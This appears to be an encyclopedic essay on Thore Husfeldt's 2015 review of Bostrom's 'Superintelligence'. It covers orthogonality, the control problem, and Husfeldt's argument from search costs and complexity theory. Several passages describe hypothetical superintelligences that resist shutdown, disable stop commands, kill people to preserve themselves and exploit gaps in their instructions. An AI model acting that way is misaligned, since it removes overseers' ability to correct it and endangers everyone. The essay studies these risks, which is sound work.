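# Thore Husfeldt's review of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

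## Bostrom's book and Husfeldt's review of it

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger from machines far cleverer than people, in his 2015 essay *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"). The library is an imaginary collection of every possible program, and the monster is the superintelligent program. Husfeldt accepts that such a program could exist and that people would struggle to control it, but he doubts that anyone will find it. "Even if a monster exists, we need never run into it," he writes, in translation from the Swedish. His reason is that there are far too many possible programs to search through.

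### What Bostrom argues

Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when Oxford University Press published the book in 2014. The book is dense but became a Times best-seller, as The New Yorker reported in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

Husfeldt describes a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent much smarter than the best human minds in every cognitive activity, including scientific creativity, good sense and social skill. Bostrom's own definition, which the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reproduces, is slightly weaker, requiring an intellect that greatly outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess computer that beats human champions meets neither definition because, as Bostrom observes, it can only play chess.

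How might such an agent come about? Husfeldt sorts Bostrom's routes into four groups:

- simulation of whole brains, for instance Einstein's brain copied neuron by neuron into a computer;
- genetically or artificially altered humans, with brain implants, or with parents who select egg and sperm cells for intelligence;
- intelligence that emerges from a network of simpler parts, as if the internet as a whole "became conscious";
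- the methods of computer science, both machine learning (his example is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*) and the older symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules of reasoning (his example is chess computers).

Bostrom can describe brain simulation, or whole brain emulation, more concretely than the other routes to superintelligence. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he imagines technicians who freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed them through an array of microscopes. Software then traces the connections between neurons in the images, and a powerful computer runs the resulting map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. He expects this to take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

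Husfeldt wrote that in 2015 none of these techniques was anywhere near even a fool's intelligence (*dumbom* in his Swedish), though he added that they were all very new on a historical timescale. Bostrom had not claimed that any of them was close. In the Conversation article he says he has no strong opinion about timing, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and advises a lot of uncertainty on both sides of that date. Husfeldt disputes Bostrom's claims that human-level machine intelligence is very likely if science and technology keep advancing, and that superintelligence would follow shortly afterwards.

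Bostrom knows that a program can exist in theory and be useless in practice. He mentions AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent given enough computing power, and adds that it would need a physically impossible amount. Husfeldt worries instead about the resources needed to find a program that real machines could run. Bostrom's article lists several promising paths but gives no estimate of the resources any of them would require.

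The intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, from human level to far above it, as machines design better machines. Bostrom traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good reasoned in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people in all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and could build a better successor. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

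The argument depends on how much more work each improvement takes than the last. Suppose a program needs one year to write a version of itself that runs twice as fast. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, the faster version finishes it in six months, its successor needs three, and the number of doublings grows without limit as the end of the second year approaches. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes a year and growth is steady. If each takes four times as much, progress slows down. In chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence grows as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how strongly a system resists improvement. In those terms, Husfeldt's doubt amounts to a claim that recalcitrance is enormous.

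In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper whose title he reused for chapter 7 of the book, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and such an AI could have any amount of that skill. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

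An obvious philosophical objection is that moral truths might motivate anyone who fully understands them, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to become good. Bostrom cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But he does not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or an agent could be superb at planning but unable to grasp moral facts. These replies show only that a highly intelligent agent could fail to become good. They give no probability that real engineers would end up with a sand-counter, although Bostrom does think such a simple goal would be easier to build in than human values.

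Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if its final goal sounds harmless, such as counting sand or calculating the decimals of pi. His reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, because some means help with almost any goal. A superintelligence that exists only to calculate pi could produce more decimals with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy with no natural stopping point. It also has a reason to keep itself running, even if it places no value on survival as such, because switching it off would end the calculation. Bostrom lists three further means: protecting one's goals from alteration, becoming more intelligent, and improving technology. He adds that an agent may have nowhere to expand if it arrives after equally powerful rivals have secured the available resources,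 and that one cannot tell which plan an agent will choose just from knowing that it has a reason to seek resources.

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence acts as people want. Husfeldt retells the example of a machine that is ordered to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom divides the possible remedies into limits on what the machine can do, such as sealing it off from the outside world, and attempts to shape its goals, such as giving it explicit rules. His earlier claims explain why he finds the problem pressing. If orthogonality holds, nobody can count on the machine to have good goals, and if instrumental convergence holds, it may resist correction. An intelligence explosion would leave little time for trial and error.

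### Husfeldt's field

Husfeldt works on algorithms. When *Filosofisk tidskrift* printed his review in 2015, he was a professor of computer science at Lund University, in southern Sweden, according to the journal's contributors' note. He also held a permanent position at the IT University of Copenhagen, which his news page says he accepted as of June 2008 while keeping his position at Lund. He became a professor in Copenhagen on 1 October 2019, according to the IT University's *Newly appointed professor makes hard explanations easy*.

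Much of his field concerns how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Barrington (2017) explains in *INFO 150*, a set of university lecture notes, that the usual measure is the number of steps an algorithm takes on the worst input of a given size. The IT University of Copenhagen's *Copenhagen launches international powerhouse for algorithm research* describes Husfeldt's speciality as exponential-time algorithms, for which the number of steps multiplies each time the input grows by one.

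Graph colouring, one of Husfeldt's research problems, illustrates this. The task is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. In exam timetabling, for example, the points are exams, links join exams that share a student, and the colours are time slots. A fairly obvious method takes roughly 3ⁿ steps for a network of n points. Husfeldt recounts how researchers spent decades lowering the 3 by small amounts, to 2.4423, then 2.4151, 2.4023 and 2.3236, until he and his co-authors reached 2.

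On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, and ignoring smaller factors, the improvement from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ steps cuts the time for a network of 50 points from about 23 million years to 13 days. But for 100 points, even the 2ⁿ algorithm would need some 40 trillion years, while an algorithm that took n² steps would finish in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A faster computer helps little, since doubling the speed lets the 2ⁿ algorithm handle exactly one more point in the same time.

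A researcher with this background will ask how the resources any proposal needs will grow, and Husfeldt asks Bostrom this question. His summary of his field's findings is gloomy: in the English version of the review, he writes that "for most computational problems we don't know what to do".

### Publication and scope

The English version was published first. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, a blog post of 16 April 2015, the mathematician Olle Häggström noted that Husfeldt had already posted an English translation on his own blog and that the essay was due to appear in *Filosofisk tidskrift*, a Swedish philosophy journal. It appeared there in issue 4, November 2015, pages 44–53. Häggström copied several passages of the English text into his post, and the wording of the two versions differs slightly. For example, Husfeldt complains in the English version that Bostrom "pays little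 attention" to the resources computation requires, and in the Swedish that Bostrom gives them almost no attention.

The editors of *Filosofisk tidskrift* placed the essay among the articles rather than with the two pieces in the book review section. They ask contributors to write for a broad readership interested in philosophy and to avoid texts that require specialist knowledge or technical skill. That may be why Husfeldt argues through an imaginary library and puts most of the arithmetic in footnotes. Many of his readers probably knew Bostrom's argument only in outline, since the Swedish translation of the book did not come out until 2017. Bergström (2019) reviewed that translation in the journal.

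Husfeldt spends about two of his review's ten pages on the control problem, where he finds Bostrom largely persuasive. He spends nearly four on the Library of Turing and the difficulty of searching it, and these pages contain his objection. Most of the last two pages discuss research that might be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives. The review entirely omits several of Bostrom's chapters, including the one on an economy of many competing machine minds.

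Husfeldt uses the reasoning behind both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence without naming either. He insists that a superintelligence can be dangerous without malice if it is very good at pursuing whatever task it has. He also repeats Bostrom's variant of the paperclip story in which the machine starts by raising its own intelligence and converts the solar system into microprocessors, an example of convergence on acquiring resources and improving cognition.

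Husfeldt says little about the intelligence explosion. He mentions self-improving technology that quickly overtakes people as one of many possible futures, and moves on after a few sentences without examining Good's argument. This leaves a gap in his own case. He asks whether people, with the computers and methods they have, could ever find a superintelligent program, but in an intelligence explosion the searchers would themselves improve, because each better machine would help to look for the next. Whether this supports Bostrom's argument against Husfeldt's objection depends on how much a moderately clever program reduces the work of finding a cleverer one, which Husfeldt does not discuss.

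## What Husfeldt accepts: the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence

Husfeldt doubts that anyone will find a superintelligent program, but he agrees with Bostrom that people who did find one would be in serious trouble, even if the program were not hostile. *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about birds who look for an owl chick to help them build nests. Husfeldt remarks that the owl will soon outgrow the birds and probably eat them. He worries even about a superintelligence in its most harmless form, which he describes as very good at pursuing a goal but without wishes of its own, consciousness or the owl's predatory instincts.

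### An obedient machine

His first example is Bostrom's paperclip maker, a thought experiment from 2003, according to Quanta Magazine. The order to make paperclips sets no upper limit and does not specify which materials the machine may use, so the machine turns people into paperclips too. A more careful order leads to the version in which the machine makes microprocessors, because a cleverer machine would be better at producing paperclips. A cap on the number of paperclips would prevent the first disaster but not obviously the second, since a machine ordered to make exactly a million can always use more computing power to check its count.

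Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine fulfils the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it did not want. Husfeldt adds that as people state the goal more precisely, the machine finds more intricate ways of failing to do what they want.

He told the story differently four years later, in an interview by Arildsen (2019) for the IT University of Copenhagen's website, *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"). In this version, a machine is ordered to make one million paperclips as cheaply as possible. It cannot carry out the order if it no longer exists, and the greatest threat to its existence is people. Husfeldt says that unless someone has told it not to, the machine will kill everybody before it makes the first paperclip. He adds that the AI would not even have to be particularly clever or malicious. He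 is right that it would not need malice, but killing eight billion people would take a great deal of intelligence, even if seeing that they might get in the way would take little.

The paperclip maker combines enormous ability with a trivial final goal, as the orthogonality thesis allows. In the 2019 version, the machine also seeks survival as a means to its goal. Survival would be just as useful to a machine that made teaspoons, as instrumental convergence implies. In the review, Husfeldt also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that a machine need not hate people to destroy them. dw2blog gives the English wording as "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

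Husfeldt likes to think about the problem in terms of Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), which Disney adapted for Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*. In Husfeldt's retelling, the apprentice orders an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub. The broom fetches bucket after bucket and continues long after the tub is full, until the sorcerer arrives just in time to save Mickey from drowning. Husfeldt blames Mickey, who failed to give a precise enough order. A superintelligent broom, he suggests, would have killed the apprentice and thrown his body into the tub. The body is 70% water, so the job would be finished quickly and elegantly. (A 70-kilogram apprentice would supply about 49 litres, so the broom might still have some carrying to do.)

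Husfeldt does not discuss a further problem that Goethe's apprentice faces. FAI's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a think-tank commentary on AI, recounts that the apprentice orders the broom to stop, but it keeps going. Either a more precise order or a working stop command would have prevented the flood. The 2019 paperclip story suggests why a superintelligence might disable its stop command.

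Husfeldt says every programmer and every legislator knows from work how instructions get misread, though such misreadings can look like a party game in which the players misunderstand each other on purpose. Programs are hard to write and laws are hard to draft precisely because any instruction that can be misread will be.

Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example. A programmer might specify that the output must be in ascending order. A program that throws the list away and returns 1, 2, 3 satisfies this specification. If the programmer adds that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input, the specification still permits a program that takes a thousand years or erases the rest of the disk. Each time, the programmer left out something that seemed too obvious to mention.

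Ordinary programs exploit such gaps in their instructions by accident. A superintelligence would compare many ways of meeting its instructions and choose the most efficient, so greater ability would make the gaps more dangerous.

A superintelligent machine would probably know that nobody wanted the apprentice dead. But that knowledge would change its behaviour only if its goal were to do what people meant, and somebody would have to give it that goal. How hard this would be is open to dispute. Engineers who can build a machine that understands human intentions may also be able to make those intentions its goal, and the story of the broom doesn't rule this out.

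### Who controls the machine, and whose values it follows

Husfeldt raises two objections to the idea that we could just pull the plug on a superintelligence. First, there may be no plug to pull. He notes that, unlike in films, one must assume that a superintelligence can foresee whatever people will try, and Bostrom describes how it could protect itself by spreading its computation over many machines. Second, Husfeldt asks who "we" are. If companies or armies develop superintelligence in fierce competition, none of them has a motive to stop, because each fears losing the race.

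This can happen even when everyone sees the danger. Suppose two firms agree that each active project adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If both continue, the risk is 10%. A firm that stops alone lowers it only to 5% and leaves the whole market to its rival. So both continue, even though they might prefer that both stopped. Most of the people at risk have no say in either firm.

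Husfeldt thinks that humanity has an unimpressive record of preventing global harm when individuals can make a quick gain. Häggström's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* describes a podcast conversation with Adam Cwejman, political editor of the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, who was more fatalistic about the same pressures. Cwejman listed the political and market forces that make it hard to change the course of AI development, and concluded that "the die is cast". Husfeldt treats the question of who may develop superintelligence as one part of the control problem, and then assumes for the sake of argument that people have solved it.

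They would still have to put human values into a form that a machine could follow. Husfeldt says this problem is as old as philosophy, and he asks again whether "we" means the species, the individual, or our descendants. He also asks whether the paperclip maker should ensure that nobody kills a child, whether it should prevent abortions too, and whether it is in an alcoholic's interest to get hold of alcohol. People disagree about abortion, so a machine that adopted "human values" would have to take sides. The alcoholic may want a drink tonight and also want to stop drinking, so even a machine that served only one person would have to decide which of his wishes counted.

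Bostrom considers asking the machine to work out what people would want, on a benevolent reading of their flawed descriptions. Hard decisions might be passed up to ever higher moral and intellectual authorities. Husfeldt finds these speculations entertaining and thought-provoking, but he asks how people could motivate a vastly superior intellect to follow their rules, even if everyone agreed on rules that captured human values and left no room for perverse instantiation. Such rules would be a successful version of the "three laws of robotics" from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

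The question seems to assume that the machine would already have its own motives, which the rules would have to overcome. In Bostrom's scheme, the rules could be the machine's final goals, and then it would need no further motive. The difficulty would be installing them correctly before the machine could resist correction.

In a footnote, Husfeldt says he particularly likes the proposal to give an AI a craving for cryptographic puzzles whose answers people already know. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and show the machine only the product. Recovering the primes is very laborious by any publicly known method on an ordinary computer, so people could reveal them as a reward for good behaviour. The proposal would appeal to an algorithms researcher because it uses the difficulty of computation, which is Husfeldt's reason for doubting that superintelligence will arrive,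 to help control one. But nobody has proved that such puzzles must be hard. A machine that craved the answers would also have a reason to steal them, or to turn the solar system into processors to work them out.

Husfeldt reports that some futurists would welcome a paternal superintelligence that relieved our Stone Age minds of ethical decisions. He compares people in that position to gorillas, whose future depends on what humans decide. He writes that if we are designing a superintelligence now, we have only one chance to make sure it treats us as well as we treat gorillas.

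In the 2019 interview, Husfeldt said that he worried less about a machine with alien values than about people who might use AI as a weapon and whose values he did not share. He told Arildsen that digital technology already allowed total surveillance that the East German regime could only have dreamt of. He thought such surveillance was hard to oppose because it can also do good. His example is a man who drinks three large beers in an hour and then gets into his car. The man's credit card, phone and car lock leave digital traces that would in principle allow someone to stop him before he drove off. Few people would argue that his privacy matters more than the schoolchildren he might run over. Husfeldt feared that a society which accepted constant surveillance on such grounds would in some sense turn its members into robots. This danger would exist even if his doubts about finding a superintelligence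 were justified.

### Why he thinks the questions worth studying

Husfeldt writes that if he is right about how hard it is to find the program, superintelligence deserves no more attention than an imminent alien invasion or demons from the sea floor. But he concedes that he may be wrong, and that he is staking the future of civilisation on the hardness of a computational problem he cannot even define. He believes his reasons are better grounded than Bostrom's extrapolations. Still, if Bostrom is right, humanity will soon be dead unless it invests in Bostrom's research agenda, so Husfeldt grants that it may be wise to take this worry seriously. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence because the stake is small and the possible gain infinite.

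The wager about superintelligence works without infinities. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which would justify a fair amount of research if it could prevent even part of that loss. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere. Husfeldt gives no probability, and without one the wager would equally justify research on sea demons. His other concessions do more to distinguish superintelligence from sea demons. He accepts that a superintelligent program is possible, and he has no proof that finding one is hard.

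Husfeldt's second reason for studying these questions is that some of the research would be useful even if superintelligence never came. A formal account of human values, for instance, might help to control a superintelligence, but it could also be applied to the ordinary algorithms that already select people's news, set their insurance premiums and filter their friends and possible spouses. Whether those algorithms' decisions fit human values is a question for both ethicists and algorithm designers, and Husfeldt thinks an "algorithmic ethics" would be valuable.

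Another candidate is program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. The sorting example shows one limit, since a proof is only as good as the specification. Husfeldt notes that even very short pieces of code have been hard to specify and verify. He attributes some of the difficulty to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he summarises as showing that formal systems cannot reason about the behaviour of formal systems. That summary is too strong. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable, but such a system can still prove a great deal about particular programs.

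Husfeldt also suggests approaching the control problem through game theory and mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested participants do what the designer wants. In a sealed-bid auction, the seller can charge the highest bidder only the second-highest bid. Bidders then have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Similar rules might make good behaviour the machine's best option. However, people might be unable to enforce their rules against a superintelligence, as auctioneers usually can against bidders.

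Husfeldt was unsure whether any of these disciplines would take up superintelligence, and thought it might depend on researchers' social habits and outside funding. Three years later, Häggström (2018) published *Thinking in advance about the last algorithm we ever need to invent* in the proceedings of an algorithms conference. Häggström was already convinced the risk was serious, so the paper is only weak evidence that the field had taken an interest.

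### From goal to ethical risk

In 2015, general AI, meaning AI not confined to narrow tasks, was the most hopeful prospect in AI research. Husfeldt ends the review by predicting that if books like Bostrom's led the public to see it as a threat, it would move from the "Goals" section of research plans to "Ethical considerations". Researchers would then face public scrutiny, as they do over dangerous viruses, animal experiments and nuclear accidents, and that pressure would create a motive to work on the control problem.

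In 2019 he told Arildsen that applications for AI research typically named general AI as a long-term aim. He asked whether a funder should support or reject a project if the applicant writes that it might be a first step towards that aim. He left the question open, but imagined that AI researchers might have to describe their safety precautions in project descriptions, as researchers on infectious diseases already did.

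Part of this has happened. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Both comparisons resemble items on Husfeldt's list. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now uses safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and reviews each model before staff may use it and again before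 release.

These reviews are close to what Husfeldt imagined in 2019, but a company runs them on its own products, and he had expected public scrutiny. Leading companies still pursue general AI while discussing its dangers, a combination his forecast did not allow for.

Husfeldt's more recent remarks on AI concern teaching. ITU's *ChatGPT* (2023), a newsletter from the IT University's dean of education, lists him among the professors who briefed colleagues on the chatbot that January. In April 2023 he discussed it on a podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions' *GPT* (2023), where he set out four models of what a university education is for and considered how GPT disrupts each. One topic was the signalling theory, which holds that a degree is valuable because it shows employers what a graduate can do. GPT weakens that signal if it can do the student's coursework. No public statement by Husfeldt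 on superintelligence from 2023 or later has been found.

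## Why Husfeldt doubts that a superintelligence will be found

Husfeldt shares most of his premises with people who expect superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

1. Functionalism is true. That is, a mind consists in what a system does, so a faithful simulation of a brain would be a mind.
2. Every possible computer program is somewhere in the Library of Turing.
3. The library therefore contains a program that thinks as Einstein did, and very probably one that thinks far better.
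4. A program's presence in the library does not mean that anyone will ever find it.

Häggström says that he, Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe the library contains a program far cleverer than people, so the dispute is about finding it. Husfeldt calls functionalism a tacit assumption of Bostrom's book, but the danger depends only on the weaker assumption that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. A philosopher who denied that the simulated Einstein had experiences would still have to worry about a program that planned and invented better than people.

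### The Library of Turing

Husfeldt modelled his library on two older ones. In Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel", the shelves hold every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to the page and 80 characters to the line. An alphabet of 25 characters gives 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books, nearly all of them gibberish. The librarians despair because all knowledge surrounds them but they cannot find it. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted the idea to genetics. His Library of Mendel contains every possible DNA sequence up to some large maximum length.

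The volumes in Husfeldt's library contain code in Lisp, an early language of AI research, though he notes that other programming languages would work too. Most volumes are useless, and many would crash the computer. The code in one prints "Hello, world!". Another contains Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitates conversation by rearranging the user's sentences. Some volume, or several together if the program is long, must contain a program that responds as Einstein would have if asked whether he likes Brahms or told to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

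Husfeldt says nobody has any idea what the Einstein program would look like. It might consist largely of a map of the connections between Einstein's neurons. Biologists have had such a map for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s. If no program that outdoes Einstein existed, evolution would have reached the limit of what logic allows in a few million generations, an idea Husfeldt finds unlikely and rather smug.

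### How long a blind search takes

Husfeldt calls it a fallacy to think that finding a superintelligence only takes patience, even though a computer can try every program in turn without getting bored. His example is the smallest program in his tour of the library, (print "Hello, world!"), which has 23 characters, each from an alphabet of 128. Suppose a computer tries a billion strings a second.

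| Length of string | Number of strings | Time for one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 13 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 78 billion years |
| 23 | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸ | 9 × 10³¹ years |

If the computer had started at the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, it would have made about 4.4 × 10²⁶ attempts by now. It would have tried every string of 12 characters and less than a fifth of those with 13. A million computers would add only about three characters, because each extra character multiplies the work by 128, and 128³ is about two million. This estimate overstates what a real computer could do, since it would need many steps to run each string and check the result, and some programs never stop.

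Husfeldt concludes that one can accept functionalism and still be indifferent to the prospects of AI. But a programmer can type those 23 characters in a few seconds. The arithmetic rules out only a search that learns nothing from its failures, and none of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence involves trying programs one by one. Häggström mainly objects that the library has structure a searcher can exploit. Husfeldt therefore needs a reason to think cleverer methods would fail too.

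### Hard problems

Husfeldt finds one reason for doubt in his own field. He writes that many innocent-looking problems are computationally hard, meaning that every known method takes time that grows too fast with the size of the input. For many of these problems, researchers have worked seriously for more than a generation without finding anything better than exhaustive search. In a footnote, he names two conjectures that make this precise, P ≠ NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

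P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. But even among 1,000 users there are more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

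Fortnow and Häggström both believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026. Ten days earlier, AI had proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) says that researchers had seen the analogue as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not carry over to P ≠ NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation.

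The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to decide whether any of the 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false meets all the conditions. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero, so doubling the number of variables squares this minimum.

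This hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm that beats the bound. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the work of a Claude model, followed almost immediately. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), a simpler refutation appeared within about a month. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n.

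Husfeldt can thus no longer rely on one of his two conjectures, but this changes little in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is itself an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities), where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

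The refutation does more to weaken Husfeldt's appeal to a generation of research, because the experts had missed an algorithm that beat the bound. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note, written two years before the refutation, on why people believe P ≠ NP. One reason it lists is that many people have failed to find fast algorithms, which "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

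Even if both conjectures were true, they would not show that an intelligent program is hard to find, because they concern the worst cases of precisely stated problems. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about". In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what practical use a proof that P = NP would still have, apart from breaking codes.

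To apply the theory, one must first state the search as a problem. Suppose the input is a quick test and a length n, and the task is to find a program of n characters that passes the test. This problem is in NP. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves it for every possible test, because some tests would encode problems like the Facebook one. But AI developers need a program that passes only one test, for intelligence. The theory does not establish whether that test is among the hard ones, and nobody has written the test down. Husfeldt admits that he cannot define the problem whose hardness he is betting on. This admission is serious, because neither conjecture applies without a definition.

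### The path that evolution took

Husfeldt names an exception to his pessimism. Nature has already found one monster, the human brain, by starting with very simple brains hundreds of millions of years ago and refining them through mutation and selection in environments that favoured cognition. So a path of small improvements leads through the library to Einstein.

A search can be far shorter if small steps toward the answer can be recognized as progress. If the computer looking for the 23-character program were told after each attempt how many characters were in the right place, it could find the right character for one position at a time, with at most 128 attempts for each, or 2,944 in all. Running a Lisp program gives no such feedback, since a program that lacks only its closing bracket still fails. Small steps can help animals, though, because one that is slightly cleverer than its rivals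 may find more food.

Evolution must have relied on such partial successes. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10⁴⁰ attempts would be enough to try every DNA sequence only up to 66 letters long, and the human genome has about three billion letters.

Husfeldt objects that people don't know how to recognise this path or how to follow it efficiently. He says that AI researchers may have thought they were on it in the 1960s, but if so they have since left it. He considered machine learning, which has since produced the leading AI systems, "an unlikely pathway" because it did not aim to build models of cognition. He gives no argument that a method must model cognition to produce it, and evolution produced cognition without aiming to model it.

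He also considers breeding intelligence on purpose, in simulated environments where clever creatures do best. He thinks this only moves the difficulty, because engineers would have to simulate a whole environment and all the brains in it instead of a single brain.

### Bostrom's estimate of the cost

Bostrom had already estimated how much computation it would take to simulate evolution, in a 2012 paper with Carl Shulman and again in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and the paper multiplies this by ten to include other animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run these 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than they work in living animals.

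The total depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Shulman and Bostrom estimate between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ arithmetical operations per second, sustained for a year. The least demanding neuron model they mention would give about 10³⁴, so their lower figure looks a thousand times too low. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, so a century of such progress would make them 10¹⁵ times more powerful, just enough to reach the bottom of the range. Shulman and Bostrom call the necessary computing power "severely out of reach".

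Husfeldt's complaint that Bostrom almost ignores how much computation is needed is therefore unfair, at least for simulated evolution. Both men think that replaying evolution in full would be hopeless, but they disagree about the shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers could avoid such waste. They might also test their creatures in a simple artificial world, which would partly answer Husfeldt's worry about simulating whole environments.

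Nobody knows how much computing this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Even their least demanding case would need ten billion K computers if the saving were 5 orders of magnitude, but a home computer could handle it if the saving were 25. This range is too wide to show whether Husfeldt or Bostrom is right.

The paper also raises a difficulty that Husfeldt could have used. Every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. People therefore cannot infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom look for better evidence in the timing of evolution on Earth and in abilities that evolved more than once. They conclude that this evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been exceedingly hard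 to evolve, and that it should still raise confidence in human-level AI.

### Copying a brain

Husfeldt supports his complaint with a passage on whole brain emulation. Bostrom writes that once technicians can automatically emulate small quantities of brain tissue, "the problem reduces to one of scaling". Husfeldt replies that to him "scaling is the problem".

Because this comes straight after the arithmetic of exhaustive search, it suggests that the work of emulation also grows exponentially. Häggström asked why it should. The number of possible brains grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but copying a brain does not require searching through them. He expected the work to grow in proportion to the size of the brain, or perhaps as a low power of it.

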